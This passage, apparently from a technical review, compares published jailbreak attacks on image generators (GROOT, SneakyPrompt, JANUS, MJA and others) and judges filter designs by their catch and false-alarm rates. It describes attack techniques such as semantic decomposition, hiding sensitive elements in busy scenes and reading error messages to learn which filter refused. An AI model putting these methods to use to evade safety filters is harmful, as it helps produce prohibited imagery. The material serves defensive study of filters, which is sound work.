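| Liu and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL together | A prohibited picture, by hand labelling | 25.45% |
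| Mustafa and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 (the paper gives both) | At least one success in four pictures, averaged over three safety checkers | 37.89% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | At least one unsafe picture in eight that passed the filters | 11.24% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | The same | 0.72% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | A Stable Diffusion variant designed to avoid unsafe content | A repeat of the original study's test | 100% |
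| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | A violation that a person confirmed | 0% |

Because rates for a single program vary this much, comparing GROOT's 93.66% with JANUS's 3.39% gives almost no evidence about which attack is better. Rates are comparable when they come from the same experiment, as with GROOT and SneakyPrompt in Liu and colleagues' table, or JANUS and SneakyPrompt in Zheng and colleagues'. Even then, the methods need similar chances to adapt, which GROOT and ART did not have.

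The two DALL-E 3 results suggest that GROOT had an easier test. On sexual content, SneakyPrompt scored 57.14% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, not far behind GROOT, but less than 1% in both later tests on DALL-E 3. SneakyPrompt's earlier successes may have come mainly from the other two generators. OpenAI may also have tightened DALL-E 3's filters since then, or Liu and colleagues may have labelled more generously. Whichever is right, GROOT would probably have scored much lower in the later tests too.

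Repeated tries could explain part of the difference. GROOT's score is the share of seed prompts that eventually succeeded, while RISE's is the share of individual prompts that succeeded. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At RISE's 13.33% rate for nudity, eight prompts would give a 68% chance of at least one success, close to GROOT's 66.67% for sexual content. But at RISE's 0.9% rate for self-injury, matching GROOT's 93.94% for self-harm would take about 310 prompts, far more than GROOT could have tried in ten minutes. GROOT's pass rate was also near 100% from the first query, so lenient filters or labels are a likelier explanation than repeated tries.

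## What the results mean for filter design

Lenient filters may account for much of GROOT's score, but stricter filters raise more false alarms, meaning they block more harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would have held GROOT's score to zero, but it would have been useless. Liu and colleagues were testing an attack and did not measure false alarms, so most of the evidence on what a defender should build comes from two later benchmarks.

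The benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested filters on both prohibited and harmless material. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories, but no harmless ones.

### Judge the scene, not the words

Semantic decomposition usually succeeded even on its own. It avoids openly objectionable words, so a list of forbidden words can't stop it. The filter has to predict what picture the whole prompt would produce.

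Keyword lists can look better in tests than they are. Zhang and colleagues put each filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, made two pictures per prompt, and counted how often at least one was risky. The average across categories was 79.0% with no filter, 24.7% with a classifier that judges the meaning of the text, and 11.9% with a keyword list. (They report the classifier's average as 17.0%, but that is its rate in the last category. The 14 rates average 24.7%.) However, they had built the keyword list from the same prompts, using the most frequent risky words in most categories and every politician, logo and cartoon character that the prompts named.

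The list did much worse when Zhang and colleagues attacked it. On a sample of 700 prompts, the share that produced a risky picture rose from 2% to 64% under MMA, an attack that replaces risky words with invented ones. With the classifier, the share rose only from 19% to 23% under MMA, but it reached 52% under MJA, which rewrites the prompt in metaphors and comes from the same research group. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack, the closest of these to GROOT, raised the share by only eight percentage points against either filter.

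A language model can read the prompt as a description of a scene, and Jin and colleagues measured how well this works. They used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 prohibited prompts and 2,000 attack prompts made with MMA. The last column below is a calculation from their rates, and it assumes that one prompt in 100 is prohibited:

| Text filter | Prohibited and attack prompts caught (%) | Harmless prompts blocked (%) | Harmless prompts blocked per prohibited prompt caught |
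|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| DistilBERT, a small trained classifier | 63.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 76.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, shown examples | 86.7 | 28.7 | 32.8 |

GPT-4o caught the most prohibited prompts, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which no commercial service could accept. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught nearly as many, with a quarter as many false alarms. Showing either model some examples roughly halved its false alarms but made it miss a few more prohibited prompts. These models are now old, and newer ones may offer a better trade-off, but the trade-off matters more as a service grows. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools.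 At that volume, even the moderation service's false-alarm rate of 0.14% would mean more than five million mistaken refusals a week, if each image were a separate request.

The MMA prompts are a poor substitute for GROOT's, because many of them contain gibberish that a language model easily recognises. Jin and colleagues' test of the Divide-and-Conquer Attack is a better guide. They ran the attack against a whole system, with GPT-4o-mini as the text filter and a separate image filter. Between 54% and 58.5% of the attack's prompts passed both filters, depending on the generator, but people confirmed a harmful picture for only 4.25% to 8% of the prompts. In most of the other prompts that passed, the rewording had presumably removed the harm along with the forbidden words, so the filters were right to let the pictures through.

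Llama Guard 2 flagged many of GROOT's prompts in the ART experiment, but its successor, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of Jin and colleagues' 15,750 prompts, harmful or harmless. That result looks more like a fault in the set-up than a fair measure of the model.

Some scenes are objectionable only because of how their parts combine, the weakness that the CoRA attack exploits. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, propose a check for such combinations as part of a system called VALOR. It starts from two lists, such as sensitive places L and inappropriate acts A, and a network f that turns text into vectors. It flags a prompt p if both of these hold for a threshold τ:

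max over ℓ in L of cos(f(p), f(ℓ)) > τ

max over a in A of cos(f(p), f(a)) > τ

The check would allow pole dancing at a party but not in a parliament. On a test set that Zhao and colleagues built, its accuracy ranged from 88.2% to 98.7% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 6.6%, depending on the models used. Some of that variation must be noise, because the results changed with the image generator even though the check runs before the generator.

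Someone also has to write the two lists in advance, and a prompt reworded the way GROOT does it might not resemble either list closely enough. VALOR's response to a flagged prompt may be more useful. A language model rewrites the prompt into a safe version, so a false alarm gives the user an altered picture instead of a refusal.

### Examine the parts of a picture as well as the whole

In the five categories where filtering was probably strict, adding sensitive element drowning to decomposition raised GROOT's success rate from 78% to 87%. That suggests some image filters missed prohibited content in busier pictures. The natural defence is to check several regions of the picture separately, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. OpenAI introduced this check along with better training, so its published improvement doesn't show how much the check contributed.

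Both benchmarks show how much the usual whole-picture classifiers miss, although neither tested crops or added harmless surroundings to a picture. Jin and colleagues used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 prohibited AI-generated pictures. Q16, a classifier based on CLIP, caught 41.0% of the prohibited ones and raised false alarms on 6.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 86.4% with 2.9% false alarms, a far better balance than on text. A model that interprets a picture may pick up a small detail that a classifier loses by reducing the whole picture to one vector. That ability isn't enough by itself, since LlavaGuard, which also interprets pictures, caught only 44.9%. It also took more than 12 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.15 seconds for Q16.

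A detector may also do better if it is given a more specific description of what to detect. Zhang and colleagues gave a small multimodal model (3 billion parameters) a general definition of each risk category, and it recognised 71.0% of risky pictures. This rose to 91.8% when they instead described the specific risky elements that people had identified for each prompt. For illegal trade, the rate rose from 2.4% to 86.0%.

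This result is less impressive than it sounds because every picture in the test was risky, so a detector that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Two larger versions of the same model scored 76.5% and 89.5% with the same descriptions, but without harmless pictures it is impossible to tell whether they were less capable or just more cautious about answering yes. A live filter also has no human notes on what is wrong with each picture. It could ask a language model to predict the risky elements from the prompt, but GROOT writes its prompts to make those elements hard to recognise.

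Checking more regions raises the chance of a false alarm. GPT-4o's false alarm rate of 2.9% would rise to 11.1% across four views if the errors were independent. Errors on overlapping crops tend to coincide, so the real rate would be lower, but a defender would probably still need a higher threshold for crops than for the whole picture. Crops also lose context, so the filter still needs to check the whole picture. A wound looks different in a first-aid diagram than it does alone, and a threatening scene may depend on two people who end up in different crops.

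### Do not reveal which filter refused

Liu and colleagues had their program search the error message for keywords to find out which filter had blocked a request. A service can easily remove this clue by using the same message for both filters.

Response time may still reveal which filter refused a prompt. A text filter can refuse within moments, while an image filter can run only after the image is generated. Hiding that difference would mean delaying some refusals, which would annoy ordinary users and probably isn't worth it.

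Even completely hiding the details of a refusal might not help much. GROOT's prompts usually passed on the first query, leaving no refusal to learn from, and the Divide-and-Conquer Attack doesn't use refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attackers learned only that the system had refused, and MJA still got risky pictures from 25% of its prompts with all four basic filters running. None of these studies compared the same attack with and without those details, so the size of the benefit of hiding them is unknown.

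Withholding the reason for a refusal mainly hurts people with harmless requests, who need some idea of what to change. A reasonable compromise is to name the broad policy, such as violence, but not the stage at which the request was refused. This tells honest users most of what they need to know, though it also helps attackers a little.

### Watch for repeated revision

The GROOT paper suggests one defence, which is to identify malicious users by their pattern of trial and error as they search for a working prompt. Liu and colleagues present this as a new idea in a few sentences, without designing or testing it.

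To detect repeated attempts at a refused request, a service would have to link each user's requests over time and check whether a new one resembles one it has just refused. After enough near-repeats, it could slow the user down, apply a stricter filter or ask a person to review the requests. The service would need to store refused prompts and connect them to accounts, which would reduce users' privacy.

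This should work best against programs that need many queries, such as SneakyPrompt, and less well against GROOT, which seldom needed a second try. An attacker could also spread attempts over several accounts, or refine a prompt on another generator and submit only the finished version.

Ordinary users revise refused prompts too. DALL-E 3's refusal text included a note that the request might succeed if they retried or adjusted it. If a filter has the 6.7% false-alarm rate of GPT-4o-mini with examples, and its errors are independent, someone who makes 20 harmless requests has about a 75% chance of at least one refusal. They will naturally reword the refused prompt. Suspending people for that would be unfair. Applying a stricter filter only to users who show the pattern seems better, because it would limit the extra false alarms to a small group.

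### Filters that fail together

Adding filters helps less if they all miss the same things. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough check for this overlap. Compared with no filter, their keyword list let through 15% of the risk, the text classifier 31%, and the two image filters 84% and 65%. If the four had failed independently, the combination would have let through the product of these shares, about 2.5%, and reduced the risk from 79.0% to about 2%, but the actual figure was 8.9%.

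The published rate for the combination on weapons and conflicts can't be right, because it is higher than the text classifier's rate for the same category. Correcting it would barely change the average. The filters clearly overlap on logos, where 2.3% of prompts still produced a risky picture with the keyword list alone, and adding the other three filters didn't change that rate.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, found that prompt filters, image filters and methods that remove concepts from the model have overlapping weaknesses. An attacker can look for these overlaps deliberately and defeat all three defenses with a single prompt. A defender should therefore choose filters that make different mistakes and test the complete system, because scoring each filter separately can make the combination look much safer than it is.

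### How OpenAI protects its current image models

DALL-E 3 is no longer available even in ChatGPT, where it was due to retire on 30 August 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. OpenAI released its current model, Images 2.6, on 4 November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, describes the previous model's safeguards. Images 2.6 has its own system card and may differ in some details.

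In Images 2.5, a language model first checks whether the request violates policy. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the prompt's intent, checks all text and images going into the generator. The same model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Using one model for both jobs lets it compare the picture with the request, but one blind spot could affect both checks.

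OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. In the larger-scale results, the two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, showed a prohibited picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Sunburst's rates by category ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences.

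An automated grader labelled the results. The prompts were a fixed set, so the test doesn't show how well the system would resist a program that revises each refused prompt, as GROOT does. The card also doesn't report how often the system refuses harmless requests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the low rate comes from better judgement and how much from refusing more.

The design clearly reflects the lesson about judging whole scenes, since both text checks interpret the request. The card does not specify whether the image check still examines separate regions, as DALL-E 3's did, or how refusals are worded. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of ongoing misuse, and sometimes suspends accounts, but the card describes this only for biological risks. None of this is evidence of GROOT's influence, since OpenAI knew about reworded prompts and used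 cropping before the preprint appeared.
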